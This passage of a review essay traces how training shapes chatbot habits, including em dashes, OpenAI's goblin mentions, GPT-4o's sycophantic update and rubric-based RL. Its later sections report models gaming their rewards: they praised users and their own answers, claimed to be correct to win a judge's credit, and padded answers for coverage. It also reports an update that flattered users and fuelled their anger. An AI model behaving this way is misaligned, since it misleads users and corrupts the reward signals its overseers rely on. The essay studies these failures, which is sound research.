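Rosser and Lee removed SFT examples, not preference pairs. Their runs were also small. The model they trained gave a usable assistant answer only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published version. Midtraining had already included Tulu 3, an earlier collection of instructions and answers that the makers of Olmo 3 reused in its SFT data, so the model had probably been trained on examples similar to the deleted ones.

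To address this last problem, the researchers repeated part of the experiment from a checkpoint saved before midtraining, with four times as much training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially against the habit of validating feelings, and training on a single subject brought out the behaviours less fully. Midtraining had apparently already taught the model some of the behaviours that SFT later seemed to bring out.

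A similar test on preference data could edit the pairs instead of deleting them. Researchers would start from an SFT checkpoint, remove bold type from both answers in every pair without changing the words, and run DPO. They would also run DPO on the original pairs and on the coding pairs alone, repeating each run several times because results vary by chance. If bold type became as common after training on the edited pairs as after training on the originals, the pairs couldn't have taught it by example, and the character explanation would gain support. If it stayed at the SFT level, differences in bold type between the answers probably caused the increase seen with the original pairs. A further run with a planted habit would show whether the procedure could detect an effect.

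The editing should matter more here than it did in SFT, because DPO trains on the contrast between two answers, and removing bold type from both leaves no difference in bolding to train on.

Existing results are mixed. Bhalla and colleagues brought formatting back almost to its earlier level by leaving the formatted tokens out of DPO, which suggests that the preference pairs were responsible. But one assistant that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained came to use more lists even though its reward model had no detectable preference for them. Deleting preference pairs worked in OLMo 2, but this doesn't settle the question because the behaviour involved was refusal, the only one that Rosser and Lee could also filter out.

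### Values at each stage of training

Researchers can also compare a model's checkpoints to find when a behaviour appears. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* does this for Olmo 3 7B, using 43,960 prompts that each force an implicit choice between two values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. An AI judge rated how strongly each answer favoured either value. The researchers ranked 265 values with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating each prompt as a match between two of them.

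The ranking changed most during the chat model's SFT and DPO stages, less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least during RL, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Values related to safety, such as responsiveness to trauma, rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Part of this shift reflects how often the model refused, because for many of these values the highest-scoring answer was a refusal. A second set of prompts, written to avoid refusals, reduced that problem but didn't eliminate it.

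*Value Drifts* (2025) reports instead that SFT sets a model's values and that widely used preference datasets hardly change them. The paper attributes this to the chosen and rejected answers in those datasets expressing similar values. When the researchers made artificial pairs whose values differed more, preference training could override what SFT had taught. The answers in Olmo 3's preference data may also have differed more, because many pairs combined one from a large model with one from a very small model, though neither study tested this.

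The Olmo 3 study also raises an objection to data attribution. After DPO, the model had learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The researchers ranked the preference pairs using Xiao and Aranguri's method. The top pair favoured complying over refusing, which seemed a plausible cause, while the lowest-ranked pair favoured refusing. Any ranking has a top and a bottom, and this one couldn't explain why the top pairs influenced the model more than the bottom ones.

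The researchers therefore tried to predict changes in values from the average of the whole dataset. Their predictions were usually better than chance and barely changed when they used only 1 percent of the data. The signals that predict these changes seem to be spread throughout the dataset. If habits of style are spread in the same way, deleting the top tenth of a ranking would leave plenty of examples from which a model could learn them.

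The effect of a preference pair also depends on the model that learns from it. In one experiment, researchers ran DPO on 16,000 pairs, then again with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The swapped pairs changed the model's values more, even though the contrasts were the same. They pushed the model towards safety, the direction in which SFT had already moved it.

The other result came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Its chosen answers are safer than its rejected ones, but DPO on them made Olmo 3 less safe. The researchers attribute this to even the chosen answers being much less safe than what the model would have written itself. Similarly, if raters always chose the less flattering of two gushing answers, training on their choices could still make a model more flattering. Counting which answer in a pair has a habit could then give the wrong prediction.

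### Style at each stage of training

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, followed the Mandarin equivalent of "it's not X, it's Y" through training. Readers in both languages associate this construction with chatbots. Five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human writing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 307 of these uses in context, 52.8 percent of them as correct but unneeded, usually because nobody had suggested X or because the answer had already ruled it out. The figure for human writers was 33.3 percent, based on only 33 uses.

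The researchers also gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. The construction became more common between the base model and SFT in all five families, and rose again after DPO in the two with a DPO checkpoint, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. In Tulu 3's preference data, 14.7 percent more chosen answers than rejected ones contained the construction. In OLMo 2's, the difference was 26.5 percent. Reward models may contribute too. Three of the five tested usually scored "not X, but Y" higher than the reordered "Y, not X", even when an AI model had rated the two versions equal in quality.

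Most of the open models don't have this habit, even though it looks well traced. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, about half the human rate. The commercial models do have it, at 2.4 to 8.7 uses per 10,000 characters, but their intermediate checkpoints and preference data aren't public. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence on training as observational and suggest repeating preference training with matched edits to the pairs that contain the construction.

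Which training stage changes a model's style can also depend on the model and the measure. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) examines how predictable stories become during training. Stories by one model, Zephyr, became about 25 percent less surprising to the base version of another, OLMo 2, after Zephyr's SFT, and DPO made no further difference. A second measure compared how well OLMo 2's final and base versions predicted OLMo 2's own stories from each stage. On that measure, DPO added a shift nearly as large as SFT's. The study used only ten story prompts.

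Two studies seem to disagree about whether base models already write like chatbots. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) counted 24 features in text from 13 models and compared their rates with those in large collections of documents. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the documents did, more than any other model in the comparison. Across four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Mahapatra found no significant difference in average overuse and concluded that alignment training doesn't make overuse worse.

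That conclusion is too strong for the data. Average overuse rose from 8 to 105 times the normal rate in one pair, from 4 to 11 in another and from 3 to 7 in a third, and fell slightly in the fourth. With only 24 features, some of them thousands of times more exaggerated than others, the test could easily miss a real increase.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings of essays, stories, news articles and other texts, and kept the continuations to similar lengths. Pangram, the most accurate of the AI detectors they tried, flagged 98.5 percent of the post-trained models' texts as AI-written and 9.2 percent of the base models'. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training.

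The prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. A base model that receives the opening of a human essay is likely to continue in that person's style. When asked to explain a topic, it may imitate explanatory web pages, which contain more headings and lists than text in general. Mahapatra offers a similar explanation for the high rates. Juzek and Ward's result also fits, since their base model hardly ever used "nuanced" when continuing human abstracts.

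A base model can write in many styles, and post-training makes one of them the default even when the opening calls for another. Both the character explanation and the theory that preference training amplifies whatever raters favour predict this. Only retraining on changed preference pairs could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Em dashes

Em dashes are perhaps the best-known sign of AI writing, and there are several rival explanations for them. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted them in essays by 12 models, first without style instructions and then with an instruction to write plain prose without Markdown. The table shows some of the results.

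| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | When told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 | – |

Freeburg's theory is that the em dash habit starts in pretraining. Web text in Markdown uses dashes to mark list items and divide sections, so a model learns to treat a dash as a boundary between ideas. When a user asks for prose, the lists disappear but the em dash remains, because it is also ordinary punctuation. Fine-tuning then strengthens or weakens the habit.

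There is little evidence for the first step. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced only four em dashes in 8,186 words, and all four could have come from one essay. The Instruct version produced none. Claude's em dashes almost vanished when the Markdown did, while GPT-4.1's mostly stayed. Freeburg attributes such differences to fine-tuning but concedes that the theory is hard to test, since both high and low rates are consistent with it.

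Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, suggests that the habit comes from old books rather than preference data. GPT-3.5 didn't overuse em dashes, but GPT-4o did, and AI companies began scanning printed books for training data between the two. The use of dashes in English peaked around 1860. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation and wonders why, if it is true, AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick*.

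At the 1860 peak, books used about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Even a model that learned its punctuation entirely from typical books of that period would use far fewer dashes than GPT-4.1 does.

Raters' dialect is an unlikely cause of assistants' heavy use of em dashes. Goedecke found only 0.22 em dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian English, roughly a tenth of the usual rate in English. There is better evidence for users' taste as a cause. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had added more em dashes because users liked them, and then remarked, "Now I think we have too many." As reported there, Altman didn't specify whether OpenAI did this through preference pairs, SFT examples or something else.

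Differences between models are the strongest evidence that post-training matters. After Meta's post-training, Llama 3.1 8B used no em dashes in Freeburg's essays. When Bhalla and colleagues trained the same base model on Olmo 3's preference data, em dashes became more common during DPO. The two studies used different tasks, so their rates aren't comparable, but pretraining alone can't explain why the same base model ended up with the habit in only one of them.

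Some models may have learned to use em dashes from other models' text. Goedecke notes that current models train partly on AI-written text, whether or not their developers intend it. The SFT data for Olmo 3's chat model includes answers from GPT-4.1, which used more em dashes than any other model in Freeburg's main comparison. The chat model could therefore have picked up the habit before any training on preference data.

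## Habits that developers have traced in their own products

Outside researchers can't inspect the rewards and training data behind ChatGPT or Claude, so it is mostly the developers who can trace habits in those products. OpenAI has published two such investigations. In the first, it traced a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a playful personality. In the second, it attributed a sudden increase in flattery to an update that combined several changes. Both explanations are plausible, and the evidence for the first is fairly detailed, but OpenAI hasn't published results from the retraining that would confirm either one.

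### A reward for playful answers

OpenAI first looked into ChatGPT's use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company was checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen both words a few times asked it to include them. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. It doesn't say how common the words were before the launch, and the use of a very rare word can nearly triple without most users noticing.

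The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found where most of the mentions of "goblin" came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions. On average, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

Some of that difference came from the Nerdy prompt, which instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Such instructions would probably make any model mention goblins occasionally, but they can't easily explain an increase over time. According to *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post about the case, use of "goblin" under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881 percent, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while under the default personality it fell by 3.2 percent. Unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt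 between those releases, training must have changed how the model responded to it.

OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

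OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the score differences. The fewest datasets that could produce 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 of them favouring the creatures. If the reward had no bias, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 40 tries. The company picked this reward out of several, which makes a chance finding more likely, but it already had a reason to suspect this one.

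The comparison doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers with goblins in them are probably more playful throughout, and a reward for playfulness should score them higher. OpenAI could have tested this by scoring pairs of answers that differed only in the wording, such as "a little goblin in your code" and "a little bug in your code". The habit could have spread even if the reward was for the jokes around the goblins, because RL reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer.

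It is also unclear whether the habit came from preference data, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the Nerdy reward. It may have trained a reward model on people's choices between answers, or it may have given an AI judge a description of the personality. In the second case, human raters might have had no influence on the goblin habit.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned creatures without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

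The same relative increase can mean very different numbers of answers that mention goblins. If the word went from 1 in 100 answers to 1 in 10 with the prompt, it might have gone from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without the prompt. Few users would notice the second change, but ChatGPT has so many users that some would.

The amplification formula doesn't predict this kind of spread. It applies to each prompt separately, so a bonus under one prompt should not change the answers to others. But a real model uses the same weights for every answer, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely elsewhere. We would expect near-equal proportions if training had multiplied the odds of the word by a similar factor everywhere.

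Tracking a model during training gives better evidence than comparing finished products, which differ in many ways. But two rates that rise together may have a common cause. For example, another reward in the same training could have slightly favoured creature words under every prompt. OpenAI would need to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward to rule this out.

The 3.2 percent fall under the default personality also fits this explanation poorly. If the habit had been spreading, goblin mentions under that personality should have risen by GPT-5.4. Perhaps other parts of training made the words less frequent again before release, or perhaps OpenAI tracked a different model, which it doesn't name. GPT-5.5 provides clearer evidence of spread in a released product. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

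OpenAI thinks the habit also passed from one model to the next through SFT. The reward made creature words more common in answers written during RL. Some of those answers then became SFT examples, and a model trained on them would use the words even more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model offers little protection against such a loop. If the starting model for RL has already learned the habit from its SFT examples, the penalty does not discourage it. SFT also helped establish the goblin habit that Bhalla and colleagues planted on purpose.

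Still, finding the words in the SFT data doesn't show how much those examples contributed. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were or report a comparison with a model trained without them. Rosser and Lee found that deleting suspect SFT examples rarely helped, although a single word is much easier to filter than a habit like presenting both sides.

The search also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. A word count alone would have put frogs on the list, so someone had to check how the model was using each word.

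Nobody has explained why the model favoured goblins in particular. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. A reward for playfulness can amplify whatever playful language a model already uses, so a small and possibly accidental preference for one kind of metaphor may have been enough to start the habit.

### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The drop is weak evidence about training, because OpenAI had removed the prompt under which most of the goblins appeared but had not changed the model. For future models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them.

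These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tried the model in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction, reprinted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids the model to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other animal or creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

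A search found no published count of creature words in any model after GPT-5.5. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed research, developers' documents and public complaints up to October 1, 2026. The complaint they describe about GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, is about dense wording, and they don't mention creatures. This is only weak evidence that mentions of goblins have declined, because Wu and colleagues chose the posts for their relevance and warn that such posts can't show how common a habit is.

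Even a model that never mentioned goblins wouldn't confirm the whole explanation, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train four versions of a model from the same starting point: one with both the reward and the creature examples, one with only the examples, one with only the reward, and one with neither. OpenAI has not reported such an experiment.

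The Nerdy reward is still the most likely source of much of the increase. It gave higher scores to answers with the words, and the words were concentrated where OpenAI applied the reward and became more common during training. The evidence that SFT examples then passed the habit on to GPT-5.5 is weaker.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious habit. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

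The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds two. If the primary signal has 90 percent of the weight, flattery lowers the answer's overall score by 0.7 points. If its share falls to 60 percent, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, and training makes flattery more common even though each signal scores it the same as before. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

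A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so this feedback doesn't consist of preference pairs. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks, and suspects that this reward model was too easy to exploit. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it can depend on what the user was asking about. If people who share their poems click it more often than people who are fixing a spreadsheet, a reward model might learn to favour whatever is common in replies about poems, including praise. Asking people to choose between two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem, because the topic is the same for both.

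The ratings also come only from users who choose to give them. Lambert can easily see why a frustrated user would press thumbs-down, but wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. These users are also rating responses to prompts they wrote themselves, which Schulman suspects causes sycophancy.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and most of the results looked good, including those of an A/B test in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Later experiments by other researchers found little desire for more flattery than assistants already offered, but the update also changed other things that people may have enjoyed.

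The A/B test had a more basic problem. According to OpenAI, such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. But the company had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, so a good result on that measure would show that the training had worked, but not that thumbs-ups were the right thing to train for.

OpenAI also had experts talk to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert sees the decision as typical of researchers and engineers, who tend to trust a measurement over a gut feeling.

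Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

### What the rollback shows

The rollback is strong evidence that the update caused the sycophancy. The behaviour appeared when OpenAI released the new version, and answers became more balanced again when the company restored the old one. But the rollback reversed every change in the update at once, so it can't show which change was responsible.

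In its account of May 2, OpenAI called its explanation of the sycophancy an "early assessment". It said that each of the changes may have contributed in combination, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The company also had examples of memory making sycophancy worse, but no evidence that it did so broadly. Some summaries are more definite. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

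OpenAI may have been able to narrow down the cause. It normally tests adjustments separately before combining them, and it says each one in this update had looked beneficial by itself. Since its release tests didn't measure sycophancy, one of those separate versions could already have been more flattering without anyone noticing. Testing each version for sycophancy would have been an easy way to check. If only the version with the thumbs reward flattered people more, that reward would be the most likely cause. If none of them did, the problem would have come from the combination.

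A full test would need more training, because just three changes (feedback, memory and fresher data) can be combined in eight ways, including no changes at all. OpenAI hasn't published results for any partial combination. This case is therefore weaker evidence than the goblin case that a particular reward caused a habit, even though the change in the product was much more obvious.

### Dense prose in 2026

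In 2026, users of the newest models have complained more about hard-to-read prose than about compliments. *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives an explanation from Jackson Kernion, who works on fine-tuning Claude at Anthropic. He says that models after Claude Opus 4.6 had more training on mathematics and code, and a lot of practice writing technical explanations for other AI models. Some rewards favoured explanations that helped an AI model understand, while others favoured explanations that people could follow.

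An AI model can keep track of far more details than a person can, so an explanation that suits a model may be too dense for a person. According to IT之家, Kernion thinks that developers have to balance more training on mathematics and code with larger rewards for concise, readable explanations. Kernion also says that Anthropic found a better balance in Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, but does not claim that it writes better than Opus 4.6.

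If Kernion is right, Claude's dense prose arose in much the same way as ChatGPT's goblins, from a reward that made sense in one setting but changed how the model wrote in others. But Kernion gives no data, and an engineer's account of training is less convincing than a comparison of scores. Anthropic could test the idea by having AI models and people answer questions about the same set of explanations. If the idea is correct, the densest explanations should help the models more than the people and score higher on the relevant rewards.

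*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and clauses that leave out "that", as in "the error the test caught". The effect was smaller in a set of essays and varied between models. This supports the readers' complaints about the dense style, but it doesn't show where the style came from.

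There are other possible causes. Wu and colleagues report that the user who complained about GPT-6 Astra suggested the model was saving tokens. A shorter answer costs less to produce, and a developer that rewards brevity could end up with sentences that pack in too much. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of a later version, Mowshowitz (2026) says the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. That would fit Kernion's explanation, but it is an impression of one model's general behaviour. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with", but didn't say what had gone wrong.

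Many habits disappear before anyone outside the developer learns what caused them. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, describes how verbal tics usually come and go in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Users notice the tic, somebody files a bug report, a website starts counting it, and the next model no longer has it. The best-known example is "You're absolutely right!" In the bug report that made the phrase famous, Claude Code asked whether to delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and the tool replied that the user was absolutely right.

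In *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026), the marketing agency Graphite compares articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 matched topics. Em dashes almost vanished in Opus 5.5, but 2,548 other words, phrases and sentence patterns were still at least twice as common as in the human articles. A measure of how far the model's overall word use differs from people's fell by only 19 percent, from 0.064 in Opus 5 to 0.052 in Opus 5.5.

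Such a large drop in em dashes, with so many other habits still in place, suggests that Anthropic targeted the dashes specifically. It could have changed its preference pairs, filtered its SFT examples or added a penalty during RL, and the counts would look the same in each case.

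## Written criteria and what traced habits show about specification

Developers write down what they want from an assistant in two kinds of document. A rubric sets out how raters or AI judges should score answers, and a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how the finished model should behave. Rewording a rubric can change an AI judge's choices considerably. Whether it also changes the habits of an assistant trained on those choices is less certain, because few researchers have reworded a rubric, retrained the model and counted the habits.

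### Recovering principles from choices

The clearest evidence about judges comes from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In ordinary constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles, its constitution. The inverse method begins with choices that raters have already made and looks for a list that would reproduce them:

1. A language model reads each preference pair and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer.
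2. A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, either voting for one answer or declaring the principle irrelevant.
4. The researchers drop principles that rarely apply or don't help, and rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

A judge then uses the top few principles to choose between answers in new pairs. If its choices match the raters', the principles are a fair summary of what the raters rewarded.

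One test reversed people's choices on pairs from AlpacaEval, so that the rejected answer counted as the winner. GPT-4o matched only 27 percent of these reversed choices when asked just to pick the better answer. When given principles recovered from 65 reversed pairs, it matched 66 percent of the choices in 65 others. Written principles can therefore override much of a judge model's default preferences. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing with the same principles, so wording may have little effect on a weaker judge.

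The researchers also tested some suspicious principles on about 13,000 choices between two answers. When only one answer had a numbered list, picking it matched the raters 73 percent of the time on AlpacaEval, 72 percent on PRISM and 62 percent on Chatbot Arena. Picking an overly long answer matched them only 52 to 58 percent of the time.

The recovered principles fit the raters' choices, but the raters may never have used them, and a different list might fit equally well. The method therefore can't show by itself whether a habit came from the raters' taste or from their instructions. Researchers could learn more by comparing the recovered principles with the rubric the raters received. If "prefer numbered lists" appeared only among the recovered principles, the rubric at least didn't ask for lists directly.

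### How a rubric becomes a reward

In rubric-based RL, a judge checks each answer against weighted criteria written for that prompt, and the points become the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that amounts to

reward = (weights of wanted features present + weights of unwanted features absent) / sum of all weights

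with negative weights counted by their size.

Suppose a rubric for the egg question gives five points for each boiling time, three for explaining how to stop the cooking and one for a tip on peeling. The plain answer gets 10 of 14 points, or 0.71, and an answer that covers everything gets 1. Adding "Great question!" to either answer doesn't change its score. If the rubric also includes a criterion weighted −1 for opening with a compliment, a complete answer gets 1 without the compliment and 14/15, or 0.93, with it.

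Even that small penalty can matter, because many RL methods compare answers only with others to the same prompt. In the experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training rescales the scores within each group. If four complete answers score 1 and four score 0.93, dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap into +1 and −1, the same result as if the scores were 1 and 0. When answers are otherwise alike, a minor criterion can therefore have as much effect as a major one, and so could an accidental bonus for a habit. By default, those experiments also have no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the main limit on such a habit is that training stops after 300 steps.

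Rubrics can also stop distinguishing between answers. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), after 600 steps of RL, all eight answers received full marks for 41.2 percent of prompts. On such prompts, any other term in the reward, such as a length penalty, decides which answers training favours.

A standard rubric format can make some habits impossible to penalise. The template in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls for 7 to 20 criteria. Critical facts get a weight of 5, completeness and clarity 3 or 4, and helpful style or extra depth 1 or 2. Pitfalls get −1 or −2, but each must begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A rubric writer can therefore penalise an omission or bad advice, but not a response that opens with a compliment or repeats itself at the end.

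### Answers that cover everything

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics whose weights were all positive, so answers never lost points for what they contained. Strong AI judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less concise, less relevant and less accurate.

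This is good evidence that an answer can score higher on a rubric by including more while getting worse overall. It doesn't test the effect of the rubrics' wording, because the four main training runs differed only in their subject and in the judge that applied the rubrics. The judges without rubrics also had their own preferences, and no humans judged which model was better. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence linking the decline to this type of criterion as correlational.

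The judge's mistakes also had a large effect. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge newly credited the model with meeting, and measured the share of these credits that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. In just over a third of the mistaken credits, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. Splitting such criteria into separate ones would be an obvious change to try.

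*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes adding prohibitions to rubrics that reward coverage. A language model looks at the parts of an answer that earned no credit and writes criteria beginning "A unit should not", where a unit is a small part of the answer. The criteria must concern what a passage does, not the point it makes, so a needless summary could lose points but a relevant fact missing from the original rubric would not.

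### Rules that name a habit

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, included rules about style in the written rubrics that its model Kimi K2 used during training to compare pairs of its own answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the core criteria favour succinct answers, discourage long itemised lists unless the task requires them, and require the model to check for unwarranted flattery and needless comments about the question. Two stricter rules prohibit opening with a compliment and explaining why the answer is good.

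The report concedes that the rules may have the side effect of making the model sound more certain than it should, because they discourage hedges and disclaimers and reward a single clear answer. Hosking and colleagues found that people overlook more errors in assertive answers, which would make this side effect harder for raters to notice.

It isn't clear how many compliments the rules prevented, because Moonshot doesn't report a version of K2 trained without them. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) also explains that K2 first learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data, which could have taught it to favor the habits the rules discourage. K2 still ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena in July 2025, so the rules didn't prevent it from doing well with voters who tend to reward formatting.

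Rubrics can also produce habits that developers then have to ban. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a model with thousands of rubrics for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. In early runs, the model learned to gain points by opening with praise for the user and praising its own answer. They added a rubric against both habits for the later stages of training.

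Self-praise can raise an answer's score because a judge may treat a claim as evidence. *OPD Before RL* describes judges giving high scores to answers that simply claim to be correct or to meet the rubric. The researchers regraded such answers with a prompt that told the judge not to reward these claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion. This changed the judge's instructions but not the rubric, which shows that the wording of each can matter separately.

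All of this is thin evidence that wording shapes an assistant's style. The training studies change whole rubrics, judges or methods, so they can't show what one sentence about style does. A direct test would train three copies of the same SFT model, one with a base rubric, one with an added rule against opening compliments, and one with an added irrelevant rule of the same length. Researchers would then count each model's opening compliments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Hao and colleagues, describes a training environment whose judge was given known biases. That environment could help show whether such a rule can overcome the judge's biases.

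There is even less evidence on instructions to human raters. GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback by separate criteria and its choices show relatively little bias towards formatting, but the dataset differs from others in too many ways to attribute this to the criteria. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment were given the same instruction but favoured different habits, so identical wording doesn't guarantee similar data. A developer could test the effect of wording cheaply by telling half of its raters to choose the shorter of two equally good answers and comparing the two groups' choices.

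### Three ways a specification can fail

**The specification doesn't mention the habit.** The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used had no criterion for padding, so an answer could become longer and less relevant without losing points. *CARE* (2026) calls this incomplete coverage and distinguishes it from a flawed criterion that a model can exploit. Incomplete coverage requires a new criterion, while a flawed criterion has to be rewritten. *CARE* proposes making these changes during training, as new habits appear. A person or program still has to notice each habit first, since some are hard to predict. For example, nobody at OpenAI would have thought to write a rule about goblins before that habit appeared.

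**A reward can favour a habit that the specification discourages.** In April 2025 the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI says that when it designed rewards, it considered both whether answers followed the Spec and whether users liked them. Its new thumbs-up reward could favour agreeable answers. When two rewards conflict, their weights determine what the model learns. Stronger wording in the Spec would have made no difference unless it also changed a reward or led to a test that could block the release. OpenAI similarly concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own".

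Even when the written criteria are the reward, a model can learn something other than what they specify. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave points for criteria that the answers didn't meet, so the model was learning to satisfy the rubric as the judge applied it rather than as it was written.

**The specification names a broad quality, but training rewards a narrow sign of it.** OpenAI asked for playful language in its Nerdy prompt, and the reward meant to encourage that personality tended to favour answers with creature words. Mentioning a goblin is easier than writing playfully and well on every subject, because a goblin fits into almost any metaphor. Compliments may similarly be an easy sign of warmth, and lists an easy sign of thoroughness, although nobody has shown that those habits began this way. Some rubrics reward such signs deliberately. For example, an optional criterion suggested in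 *Rubrics as Rewards* gives credit for stating "The final answer is (B)".

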